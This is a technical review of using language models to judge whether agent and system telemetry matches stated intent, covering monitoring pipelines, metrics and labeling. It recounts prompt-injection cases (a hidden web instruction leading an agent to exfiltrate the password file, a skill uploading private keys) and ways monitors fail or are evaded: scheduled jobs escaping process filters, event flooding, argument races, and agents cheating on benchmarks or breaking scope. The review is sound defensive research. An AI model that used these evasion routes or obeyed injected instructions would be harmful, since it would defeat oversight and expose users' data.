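# Using language models to judge whether observed system behavior matches stated intent

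## What does such a judge decide, and from what evidence?

Computers keep records, known as telemetry, of what their programs do, such as which files a program opened, which other programs it started and which hosts it connected to. Security researchers have worked on automatic ways to find intruders in these records since about 1980. Large language models can be used to automate a related check. The model receives the telemetry and the stated intent, which describes the purpose of the program, device or AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools), and returns a verdict on whether the two agree. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

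Suppose the telemetry records a process reading every file in a project folder, packing the files into a compressed archive, and uploading the archive to a host outside the company. If the stated intent is "nightly backup to that host", all three actions match it. If the stated intent is "format the source code", only the reading matches, because a formatter has to read source files but has no reason to archive or upload them. The events are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart from the telemetry alone.

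Small changes make the example harder to judge. If the stated intent is "nightly backup" with no host specified, the judge has to decide whether this host is a plausible destination, and the telemetry may not contain enough evidence to tell. If the intent specifies one host and the upload goes to another, the record differs from that of a correct upload by only one address.

### A function of two inputs

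The judge is a function J(I, T) = p that takes a stated intent I and a record of behavior, or trace, T. Its output p is the probability that T contains behavior that I does not cover. Such behavior is a mismatch, whether or not anyone meant harm by it. A yes-or-no decision requires a threshold on p. Checking the judge's calibration requires separate tests of whether, for example, about nine in ten traces given a p of 0.9 contain a mismatch.

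Conventional detectors, which use no language model, mostly work without I. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) divides them into two families. Signature detection searches T for behavior defined in advance as undesirable. It catches known attacks promptly but has trouble with attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may be able to train the system to treat his activity as normal. Current products mix the two. Correlation rules fire when several individually harmless events occur together, statistical baselines flag unusual volumes or times, and trained models score either event features or provenance graphs. Provenance graphs link processes, files and network addresses by the events between them.

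In the backup example, a signature would catch the upload if the destination were already on a blocklist. An anomaly detector would catch it if the machine had never sent out that much data before, but it would also raise an alarm on the first night of a legitimate backup.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) formalizes the two-input task for offensive security work, where an AI agent attacks a client's systems with permission and within agreed limits. The intent consists of a static policy that applies to every job and a user's message that gives the goal and limits of the particular job. The trace is the agent's sequence of tool calls (requests to run a command, fetch a page and so on) with their outputs. A post-hoc judge reads the finished trace. A pre-execution judge runs before each call, sees some or all of the trace so far plus the proposed call, and returns 0 to let the call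 run or 1 to reject it. The same call can be legitimate against one host and a breach of the engagement against another, and only the user's message contains the information needed to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a web search can be ordinary research, but it can be cheating if the user has set the agent a known benchmark task and the agent is searching for the answer.

Other designs prepare more of the evidence in advance. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defense for tool-using agents, the judge handles only the calls that two earlier layers could not decide. For example, neither layer can decide a call that uses an account number from an untrusted document, even when the user asked for that number to be used. The judge receives the user's prompt, the call under review, the origin of each argument, a short window of earlier calls, and an excerpt from each untrusted document that supplied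 an argument.

A judge that returns p = 0.5 might have found evidence on both sides, or it might have found that the record lacks the relevant event. An analyst would want to respond differently in each case, but the probability alone may not show which one applies. *SkillConsist* (2026) uses a separate label for missing evidence. It compares what agent skills, which are packages of code and instructions that add abilities to an AI agent, declare with what they implement. It labels each comparison Supported, Contradicted, or, when the evidence is incomplete, Unknown.

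### Earlier comparisons of behavior with purpose

The comparison is older than language models, and the older versions differ mainly in what stands in for I.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, used a program's past behavior as a substitute for a statement of its purpose. They slid a short window along traces of system calls from normal runs and recorded in a table which calls followed each call, and how many places later. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start a process or connect to a host. A new trace is abnormal to the extent that it contains pairs of calls missing from the table. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatching pairs out of a possible 18, or 22%. The table of normal behavior for the mail program sendmail was small, with only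 about 1,500 entries from 112 test messages that generated over 1.5 million system calls.

Forrest and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the parameter values of system calls, their timing, and whatever the program does between them. A backup program that began sending its archives to an attacker's host could therefore produce the same sequence of calls as before. Later critics also faulted the method for false alarms and for its vulnerability to mimicry attacks, in which an intruder arranges calls to look normal.

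Ko and colleagues (1997) instead used specification-based detection, in which an expert writes down the intended behavior of each privileged Unix program (one that runs with administrator rights) as a security specification. A monitor then checks the program's audit trail against it. UC Davis' project page, *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, explains that misuse detection can catch an exploit only if the vulnerability is already known, and such vulnerabilities are often subtle and hard to find. A specification also allows rare but intended behavior that an anomaly detector would flag. The drawback is that someone has to write a specification for every program.

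*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) used existing text, the descriptions of Android apps in the Google Play Store. Its prototype, CHABADA, extracted topics from the descriptions of 22,521 apps and grouped the apps into 32 clusters, such as "navigation and travel". It then listed the sensitive programming interfaces in each app's code, meaning those behind a user permission such as location or text messages. Within each cluster, a one-class classifier, which learns only what typical members look like, ranked the apps by how much they differed from the rest. The description was used only to choose an app's peers, so an app can still be an outlier even if its description openly mentions the unusual feature.

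A fourth ancestor is *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), an internet standard for networked devices with a narrow purpose. The device gives the network the web address of a file in which the manufacturer lists the communication the device needs. In one example, a light bulb has to reach a single rendezvous service, so every other connection is unwanted. In another, a printer accepts print jobs from anywhere, opens its management page only to the local network, and refuses everything else. Once the network has fetched the file, ordinary network equipment can enforce the list without a model.

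An advantage of using a language model is that the intent can be stated in ordinary prose. Nobody has to translate "nightly backup to that host" into a formal specification or find a thousand similar programs for comparison. Whether models can make this judgment reliably is a separate question.

### Malicious, unusual and mismatched

These three properties overlap in practice, so it is easy to measure one and report another. CHABADA's outliers include clear examples of one property occurring without another.

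The app London Restaurants read the phone's device identifier, phone number and user accounts, and sent them to an advertising service that the app's description never mentioned. Gorla and colleagues call this "possibly" malware and "certainly" unexpected. SoundCloud came out as an outlier mainly because it records audio, which is rare in its cluster but is part of what the app openly offers. Two poker games came out as outliers because they did *not* access sensitive information, in a cluster where advertising libraries that do so were common.

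Malicious behavior can also match stated intent. If a user asks an agent to write ransomware and send it to a list of victims, and the agent does so, the trace fits the request. A judge that looks for mismatch should pass this trace, and some other control has to stop the attack.

Gorla and colleagues also checked the top five outliers in every cluster by hand, 160 apps in all. They found 42 with covert behavior that worked against the user, 20 with covert behavior that was not necessarily harmful, and 98 whose descriptions properly covered their sensitive behavior. The ranking was therefore right 26% of the time as a detector of malice and 39% of the time as a detector of mismatch, which also counts the 20 dubious apps as successes.

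*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 49,943 skills from a public registry called OpenClaw. Using a fixed list of 29 capabilities, it compares what each skill's metadata declares with what its code and instructions contain. Capabilities that are present but undeclared are mismatches in the sense above. Some skills also declare capabilities that their code and instructions lack. These are promises or permissions the skill never uses, often left over from copied templates. About 80% of skills had at least one deviation of either kind.

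Wu and colleagues then sorted 163,754 deviations by cause and attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. They used rules and a language model to do the sorting, so the exact split may be off, but only a very bad classifier would reverse it. In one group of 140 deviations, skills read one file and wrote another without declaring it. Only 8% of those looked adversarial, and most seemed to be routine data handling.

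Both of these studies supply a stated purpose and examine code. Researchers who work with raw telemetry mostly give the model events without a stated purpose and ask whether the activity is malicious. A good score on that question is weak evidence that a model can judge the backup example, where the answer depends on the purpose.

### What the records contain and omit

System calls and audit logs are the lowest-level evidence of what a system did. *MalSkillBench* (2026), for example, runs agent skills in a sandbox and records attempts to open network connections, domain name look-ups, file accesses, and "execve" events, each of which marks the start of a program. A checker can determine whether any items on a list of known domains, paths and commands appear in these records, but the records do not show the purpose of an action. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that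 such a log cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious payload, and that the agent's own tool-call log misses whatever a shell command goes on to start.

Network flow records summarize connections by address, port, time and volume. They normally omit content, so a large transfer to a storage provider might be someone backing up a folder or stealing it. Records made on the network rather than on the machine usually don't identify the process responsible either.

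Agent traces are the richest source of evidence. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs, memory operations, messages between agents, and final responses. The user's request is often in the same file as the behavior, which probably explains why so many tests with a stated purpose use traces. But Wang and colleagues warn against treating influence as justification. A tool's output can sway a decision without supporting it, and a false item in memory can cause an action without justifying it. They also found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. A judge that reads an ordinary trace relies on the software that wrote it to have recorded events accurately.

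Code sometimes substitutes for all of these, as in CHABADA and the study by Wu and colleagues. Code shows what a program could do, but a capability in the code may never run, and the code doesn't include instructions that arrive over the network at run time.

### What counts as stated intent

A user's request is the most specific form of intent but also the least complete. A user who writes "Fix the failing test" doesn't mention installing a missing library or reading the configuration files, but most users would accept both. They would probably not accept deleting the test. The judge has to infer which unstated actions the user would accept. Caldwell and colleagues treat this inference as the central difficulty, because the writers of a fixed policy can't list in advance the limits of a request they have never seen.

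Descriptions of tools and skills come from their developers, who may be the ones under suspicion. Wu and colleagues describe a skill presented as a messaging integration whose metadata contained instructions for the agent to use it for every question and silently route each interaction through a background script. They conclude that a skill's own description is not enough to establish trust. By definition, there is also no mismatch to find when an attacker declares the harmful capability accurately in dull words.

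Permission lists are exact but coarse. Anyone who installed London Restaurants had to accept its access to user accounts, so the app stayed within its permissions even though it went beyond its description. A judge given the permission list as the stated intent I would therefore reach the opposite verdict from one given the description. Permission lists are also often too broad. Gorla and colleagues cite studies in which almost 30% of Android apps requested more permissions than they used.

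Device profiles are also exact, but only for a narrow range of devices. Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers, because a manufacturer cannot foresee a laptop's specific pattern of communication. They also call the contents of a profile "not directives, but suggestions", which leaves the final decision to the local network administrator. A profile can therefore be wrong for a particular site, even though it is the most formal kind of statement of purpose.

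### Scoring the verdicts

To score a judge, a tester needs cases with known answers. Call a case positive if the judge ought to flag it. True positives (TP) are positive cases that it flags and false negatives (FN) are positive cases that it misses. False positives (FP) are negative cases that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are negative cases that it leaves alone. The common measures are these:

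- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive cases that the judge catches.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negative cases that it flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall both are. It takes no account of true negatives.
- Matthews correlation coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance.

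Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the Matthews coefficient because a judge scores well on it only by doing well in all four categories of the confusion matrix, whereas accuracy and F1 can be inflated when one class is much larger than the other.

In security work, one class is nearly always rare. If 10 of a day's 100,000 events are malicious, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 9 of them, but it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless events. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real, which is a precision of 8%. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

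A test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless cases hides this. The table shows the same judge on both mixes, with the same recall and false-positive rate.

| Measure | 1,000 malicious in 2,000 | 10 malicious in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.90 | 0.27 |

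Accuracy rises even as the alarms become nearly useless, because almost all the correct verdicts are on harmless events. A judge that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the second mix.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, and the Matthews coefficient where sampling has inflated the share of attacks. The table suggests that the advice about the Matthews coefficient has limits, since the coefficient also drops from 0.90 to 0.27 with no change in the judge. No single score from a balanced test carries over to deployment, but recall and the false-positive rate together can if the cases are similar. A reader can then use them to calculate precision for any base rate (the share of cases that are positive). Both figures have to come from the same threshold and test set, because a lower false-alarm rate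 can simply reflect more missed attacks, as *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

The arithmetic goes back to Axelsson, who imagined a small site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. He calculated that with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the same detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. He thought staff would start to ignore a system well before half its alarms were false, but his evidence came from studies of industrial plant operators because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

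False-alarm rates improved slowly for a long time. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still had rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions near one in 1,000. At one in 100, a day with 100,000 events produces about 1,000 false alarms.

In the benchmark for judges that Caldwell and colleagues built, 7.7% of 4,897 tool calls are scope violations, meaning actions outside the limits in the user's request. The tasks were designed to tempt agents into these violations. At that base rate, the judge in the table would reach 99% precision, but its precision would be considerably lower on ordinary jobs if violations there are rarer.

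Whether the judge looks for malice or mismatch also changes the base rate. Intrusions are rare, but undeclared behavior is common, at least among agent skills. Because 80% of the skills in the OpenClaw registry deviate from their stated behavior, a competent judge of mismatch would hardly ever flag a skill that had none. But a reviewer who wanted only the malicious skills would still have to go through close to 40,000 flagged ones.

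## How are system events turned into something a model can judge?

One shell command can produce thousands of system calls, most of them irrelevant to whether the command was appropriate. Before a model can judge these events, other software has to record them, discard most of them, trace the remaining events to the request that caused them, and write them out as text next to the stated intent. Any of these steps can lose an event the model needs to make the right judgment.

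AgentSight, the monitoring system that Zheng and colleagues built for AI agents, handles every step from recording system events to judging them. In their main test, they told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions, which got the agent to read the machine's password file and send it to an outside server as if that were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and gave the result to a second model, which returned a high-confidence attack score and classified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

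The conclusion is about mismatch, but Zheng and colleagues prompted the second model to act as a security analyst, so the test doesn't distinguish detecting a mismatch from detecting malice. It is also a single case, and their other two cases cover different problems: an agent that kept repeating a failed web search, and a team of six coding agents that blocked one another by locking files. The paper gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often AgentSight would raise the same alarm over a legitimate build.

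### Capturing the events

AgentSight collects the request and the actions separately. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. An agent exchanges encrypted messages with its model, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's send and receive functions, where the text is readable. Other probes run in the kernel when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to a host. The agent's code stays unchanged, and the agent can't hide an action by leaving it out of its log.

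*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much an agent's own log can miss. A citation-checking skill has an added instruction to run a script called sync_cache.sh before reporting. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside host, then checks the citations as expected. The agent's log shows one successful tool call, while the system calls show a transfer program opening the key file and connecting to the host.

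This kind of monitoring slows an agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed three coding tasks, three times each, with and without AgentSight, and found slowdowns of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports AgentSight slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks on another machine, which also average 2.9%. The average looks reliable, but the figures for individual tasks are probably mostly noise, because the time an agent spends waiting for its model varies from run to run.

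Records of system events are incomplete. They usually contain the name of a file but not its contents. A network system call contains only a numerical address, so *Tether* (2026), a policy checker for agents, combines system calls with the logs of a web proxy, which hold the full address, headers and body of each request. Some operations don't appear at all. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Agent-Warden* that their monitor misses files that a program maps into memory and requests it submits through io_uring, a newer Linux interface for input and output. Fast software commonly uses both techniques, so a record that shows no such operations is weak evidence that none happened.

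The monitor can also fail to keep up. The kernel writes events into a buffer of limited size, and a separate program empties it. In a common type of Linux tracing, new events silently overwrite old ones when the reading program falls behind (*WOOTdroid*, 2026). *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses by performing a known number of actions, such as starting a program 50,000 times, and counting how many appeared in the record. The four tools that build provenance graphs lost 90% to 100% of the events in most workloads. A fifth tool, eAudit, which writes out a plain stream of events without building a graph, lost none.

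These were heavy workloads, and an agent fixing a bug would produce far fewer events. But an attacker can create a heavy workload on purpose. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) reports that a process flooding the system with calls made Sysdig, a widely used monitor, drop more than 98% of events on 32-core machines. If a judge finds no connection to an outside host in such a record, the event showing one may have been dropped. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that at least counts the events it drops. Including that count in the prompt would add almost no text and would give the judge a reason to answer "unknown" instead of "no".

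Some events reach the record with the wrong details. Houssel and colleagues describe a race in which a program changes a file name in its own memory after the monitor has read it but before the kernel uses it. The record then shows a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. In the Linux version they examined, 282 of 407 system calls take arguments that are vulnerable to this attack, including 96 that point to a file name or file handle. Probes that run deeper in the kernel, after it has copied the arguments, resist the attack. Probes that fire only at the start of a call also record operations that the kernel then refuses, so a judge could mistake a blocked attempt to read the password file for a successful one.

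### Filtering by process ancestry

AgentSight keeps events only from the agent and its descendants. It tracks process creation to identify those descendants and discards all other events inside the kernel. Filtering early reduces the slowdown from monitoring, as Houssel and colleagues found when they ran two identical workloads side by side and monitored only one. A process-heavy workload slowed by 0.45% when events were filtered before the probe ran, compared with 1.66% when the tool recorded everything and filtered afterwards.

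Ancestry is a good filter unless an agent gets another process to do the work. In an example from Bao and colleagues, an attacker has an agent set up an hourly job by writing a script and an entry in the system's schedule. The agent then exits. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the machine. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight would discard these events, and its judge would receive a record only of the agent writing two files and exiting. Bao and colleagues infer this from AgentSight's design and leave a side-by-side run to future work, but the inference seems sound.

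Other filters select events by file location. The monitor in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* ignores routine access to system libraries and interpreter caches, but always keeps events involving certain sensitive files, such as those that expose a process's environment variables. Ignoring a directory is safe only if an attacker can't put anything useful in it.

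### Linking events to the request that caused them

A session can contain dozens of exchanges between an agent and its model, and judging an action requires knowing which exchange led to it. AgentSight combines three clues to identify the exchange: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call's arguments.

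Zheng and colleagues write that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong, since time and matching text are only correlated with cause. The compilation in their overhead test took 92 seconds, much longer than a half-second window, so AgentSight would have to rely on ancestry and matching text for most of the compiler's events. Matching text can also be ambiguous, because two replies may mention the same file.

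AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues' system, attaches a label in the kernel instead. When it recognizes a new prompt in the decrypted traffic, it gives a number to the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the number. If a numbered process writes a file, the file gets the number too, and so does any process that later opens or runs that file. Network sockets carry numbers in a similar way. In the scheduled-job attack, the scheduler picks up the number when it opens the agent's files, so the reverse shell an hour later still has the original request's number.

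Bao and colleagues ran this attack and recorded 165 raw log entries. A model read the linked events and returned a threat level of 5 with a confidence of 0.95. In their other case, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it by running a shell command the user had not asked for. The model reported "intent deviation" among its findings, with a confidence of 0.90. The labels add more overhead than AgentSight's guesses, slowing the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

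Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a configuration file that many programs read, all of them could get the agent's label, even if the edit affected only a few. AgentLoupe limits the spread by issuing a new number for each prompt and storing a pointer to the old one. Agent-Warden tracks labels through files in much the same way, but accepts some false links by design. When a child process exits, Agent-Warden links the parent to whatever the child touched, even if the parent never used the child's output. It can also lose true links, because its file labels disappear when the machine restarts or the kernel clears the file's entry from memory.

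Cui and colleagues ran one scripted scenario 30 times on each of two machines with each of two versions of their software, and recovered the expected chain every time. That shows the mechanism is repeatable, but a scenario written to exercise the rules is weak evidence of how it handles messier sessions. Bao and colleagues state that they have not measured how often their labels are wrong or missing, or the accuracy of the model that reads the result. A false link can make a judge blame a request for something unrelated to it, while a missing link can make an action the user asked for look unprompted.

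### Merging events and writing them as text

Whether merging 521 events into 37 is harmless depends on what the merged entries leave out. Listing a directory, for example, triggers a series of calls that read the directory and look up each file's details, and *Tether* replaces them with one abstract action. It also tracks which files a process reads and, if the process then sends data over the network, records an upload of each one. "Uploaded this file to that host" is much easier to judge than a list of reads and sends, but it is partly a guess. A code formatter that read a whole project and then contacted a server to check for updates would presumably appear to have uploaded the project.

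AgentSpy compresses further, summarizing a run as a list of commands, files and hosts with a count for each. In one run of a citation-checking task, a short piece of code contacted the publication database Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles, and the summary adds these contacts to the host's total. Bühler and colleagues chose this form because it makes repeated runs easy to compare, and they analyze it with rules instead of a model. The summary doesn't preserve the order of events, so a judge given only the summary couldn't tell whether the agent ran the tests before or after it committed the code.

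The remaining events have to be converted to text. Raw log lines are already text, but there may be too many to fit in the model's input. According to *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), detailed Windows logs run to millions of lines within a few minutes. That benchmark therefore also uses a shorter form, in which each line gives the subject, action and object of one edge in a provenance graph.

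*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) compared such formats. The models had to name the attack techniques present in kernel events, a task that involves judging malice without any stated intent. They ranked the techniques worse from raw logs than from a graph. Full provenance graphs gave better accuracy, but they were so long that the model returned nothing in up to 49.76% of cases. With a compact graph, the model always returned an answer, though it was slightly less accurate case by case. The compact graph is therefore the better choice for a monitor that has to run unattended.

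Some designs use a language model for the conversion. *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite a log as a structured paragraph that names each entity with its identifier but leaves out "irrelevant identifiers" and low-level details. The model has to decide what is irrelevant without knowing the system's purpose. In the backup example, a summary that replaced the destination address with "an external server" would make the case impossible to judge.

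### Adding the stated intent and asking for a verdict

The messages AgentSight intercepts include the user's request, so it doesn't need a separate statement of intent. It formats the linked events as a structured log and sends the log in a prompt to the second model, which returns an explanation and a confidence score. AgentLoupe's model also cites the events that support each finding, so an analyst can check the finding without rereading the whole trace.

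Intercepted messages, however, can contain an attacker's instructions as well as the user's request. In the C project case, the traffic would have included both, since the agent's model had to read the web page to be misled by its hidden instructions. Sending the password file matches those instructions, so the judge has to recognize that only the user's words count as intent. AgentSight's second model did this in the one case reported.

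Even with the right intent and a complete list of events, many questions have no answer in the record. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected 1,361 rules from the files in which 64 popular software projects tell coding agents how to behave. They sorted the rules by the evidence needed to check them:

| Evidence needed | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One system event | 29% | Never push to the main branch directly |
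| Several events, with their order or data flow | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |
| Contents of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables over another |
| None that the system records | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

A judge with every event but no file contents could check at most 45% of these rules. About three-quarters of the rules that leave some evidence in the system also require knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command runs the tests. A judge given only the rule and the events would have to guess this information.

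### Matching known indicators before asking a model

*MalSkillBench* uses a model more sparingly. It tests whether the malicious agent skills generated for the benchmark do what they were designed to do. Each skill comes with a list of expected evidence, such as a domain it should contact or a file it should read. The pipeline installs the skill in a sandbox, gives a coding agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose, and records the system calls of the agent and all its descendant processes.

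Two layers then examine the record. Layer 1 searches for the listed indicators (domains, paths and commands), ignoring traffic to the agent's own model provider. It gives the same answer every time, but it misses an attack that reaches the same end by other means. In layer 2, a model (GPT-5.4-mini) reads a summary of the top network, file and process events together with the expected behaviors. It marks each behavior as observed, not observed or ambiguous, and gives a confidence score. A skill passes if layer 1 finds an indicator or if layer 2 confirms a behavior with a confidence of at least 0.7.

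Skills that attack through code left a median of seven matched items of evidence each, while those that attack only through written instructions left no trace in the system calls. For the latter, the model reads the agent's reply. The skill passes even if the agent noticed the attack and refused, because the refusal counts as evidence that the malicious content was there. About 1,300 of the 3,214 accepted skills are of this kind, so their "runtime verification" depends mainly on a model's judgment of the agent's reply.

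Two researchers reviewed 300 accepted skills and agreed with the pipeline on all of them. The sample contained no rejected skills, so it doesn't show how many of the 543 rejected candidates worked. The model's task was also easier than AgentSight's, because it was given a description of a particular attack and had to determine only whether that attack had occurred, not whether the behavior fitted the skill's advertised purpose. A monitor in ordinary use has no such description. It could still check for known bad domains and commands before calling a model, in which case layer 1 would be a conventional signature detector.

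### Verdicts when low-level steps are hidden

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how much worse a judge performs when it reads a reduced record, using 2,203 cases from four benchmarks of agent behavior. The records consist of tool calls and their results, not system calls. The judge's task varies between benchmarks. In AgentDojo, it must decide whether the agent completed the user's request without carrying out unauthorized actions planted in tool outputs, which is close to a test for mismatch. In the others, it must decide whether a run was safe, whether a particular step was correct, or which of two runs was better.

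Sheshanarayana and Goli prepared a full version of each record, one with part of it hidden, and one with the hidden part restored. They hid material in three ways: collapsing several tool calls into a single higher-level action, presenting some of the work as delegated to another agent, and replacing early history with a marker. They never reran the agent, so the behavior and the right answer were the same in all three versions. Seven models judged the records using four procedures.

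The main measure is the share of verdicts that were right on the full record but became wrong or unusable on the reduced one. It was 31.0% for collapsed tool calls, 30.9% for delegated work and 20.3% for shortened history. The procedures failed in quite different ways. The middle columns of the table show what happened to correct verdicts when tool calls were collapsed. The last column gives the share of correctly rejected bad runs that the judge approved on the reduced record. It covers all three kinds of hiding, on the two benchmarks with a clear distinction between good and bad runs.

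| Procedure | Became wrong | No usable verdict | Bad runs newly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Check first whether the evidence suffices | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| May ask for the hidden steps | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Check the evidence, then audit the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

Direct judging has the lowest total failure rate but the most dangerous errors. When steps were hidden, it newly approved 41.3% of the bad runs it had caught before, but newly rejected only 6.6% of the good ones. This makes sense, because hiding part of a bad run often hides the bad part. The more careful procedures abstain more often, which is safer if a person can review the abstentions, but a 40% abstention rate leaves that person a lot to read. Permission to request the hidden steps helped less than one might expect, perhaps because the judges used it in only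 37.4% of cases.

Restoring the hidden steps corrected 85.5% of the failures but made 5.2% of the previously correct verdicts wrong. A smaller experiment, with two models and two of the benchmarks, tested which details mattered. Asking again with the same reduced record corrected 23% to 33% of the failures. Restoring the names and order of the hidden actions, without their arguments or results, corrected 34% to 54%, and restoring everything corrected 74% to 83%.

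Asking again fixes some of the failures without any new evidence, so part of the 31% is probably ordinary instability in the judge. The gap between partial and full restoration is more worrying for telemetry, where a typical record has the names of actions but few of their contents. The numbers may not carry over to system calls, because nobody has repeated the experiment on them, and replacing a block of steps with a marker removes more detail than merging similar events. Still, the result is a good reason to store the raw events next to the merged ones, so a judge or an analyst can retrieve them when the summary isn't enough. This would recover detail lost in merging, but not events that the monitor dropped or filtered out before storage.

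## How is the right answer established when a judge is tested?

Testers score a judge against a set of known answers, called the ground truth. To establish whether activity is malicious, a tester can attack a machine and record what the attack did. Establishing whether behavior matches stated intent is harder, because someone also has to decide what the intent covers. In both cases the ground truth contains mistakes, which can raise or lower the judge's score.

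### Staged attacks and simulations

Much of the labeled telemetry researchers use comes from Transparent Computing, a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Xanthus* (2020) describes a two-week exercise in 2018 in which attackers broke into machines running five different provenance recorders. Researchers label the telemetry by searching it for the programs, files and addresses named in written reports of the attacks.

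The reports describe the intrusions only in broad steps (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*). Documentation can also miss part of an attack. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025), in *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, examined a 2019 DARPA exercise with about 1,000 Windows machines. In the first attack, four machines that the documentation never mentions connected to the attackers' control server in exactly the same pattern as the compromised ones. A tester who relied on the documentation would label that traffic harmless and penalize a judge for flagging it.

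The harmless activity can be just as misleading. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on public datasets and found that artificial background activity made harmless events too easy to recognize, as conspicuous attacks did for malicious events. Guerra and colleagues tested a simple list on four DARPA datasets, flagging any program whose name or path had not appeared in training. At the thresholds they chose, the list had a higher F1 than every trained detector, although no F1 was above 0.28. A good score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a judge can interpret behavior.

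A simulator can label every event exactly because it generates each one for a known reason, but its logs may be unrealistic. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* explains that simulated logs look fake when a generator writes each entry independently, because the entries don't describe one consistent sequence of events. A judge could then score well by spotting inconsistencies that real attacks don't produce.

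Testers can also build the answer into the task. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents 30 security tasks that they can complete only by breaking the stated limits, so completing one proves a scope violation. But an agent can break the limits without completing the task. A model reading the traces found 331 violations that the automatic check had missed.

### The dispute over the DARPA labels

Suppose malware reads a machine's password file, which the login service also reads. In a provenance graph, the login service is two links from the malware. Strict labels cover only the malware and whatever else the reports tie to the attack, while looser labels also cover the neighbors, including the login service.

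In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) criticize three loose ways of labeling data as malicious: marking everything within two links of a malicious node, whole batches of events, or every descendant of a compromised process. They checked the DARPA documents against the data by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had marked thousands. These strict labels come from work on their own detector, Orthrus, which Jiang, Bilot and colleagues designed to give analysts fewer nodes to inspect (*ORTHRUS*). Strict labels favor such a detector, but they can still be correct.

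The argument for leniency is that a near miss can still be useful. *threaTrace* (2021) doesn't count an alarm as false if a malicious node is within two links of the flagged node, because an analyst who investigates the alarm would find the malicious one. This is reasonable if such alarms lead analysts to attacks more often than random alarms would.

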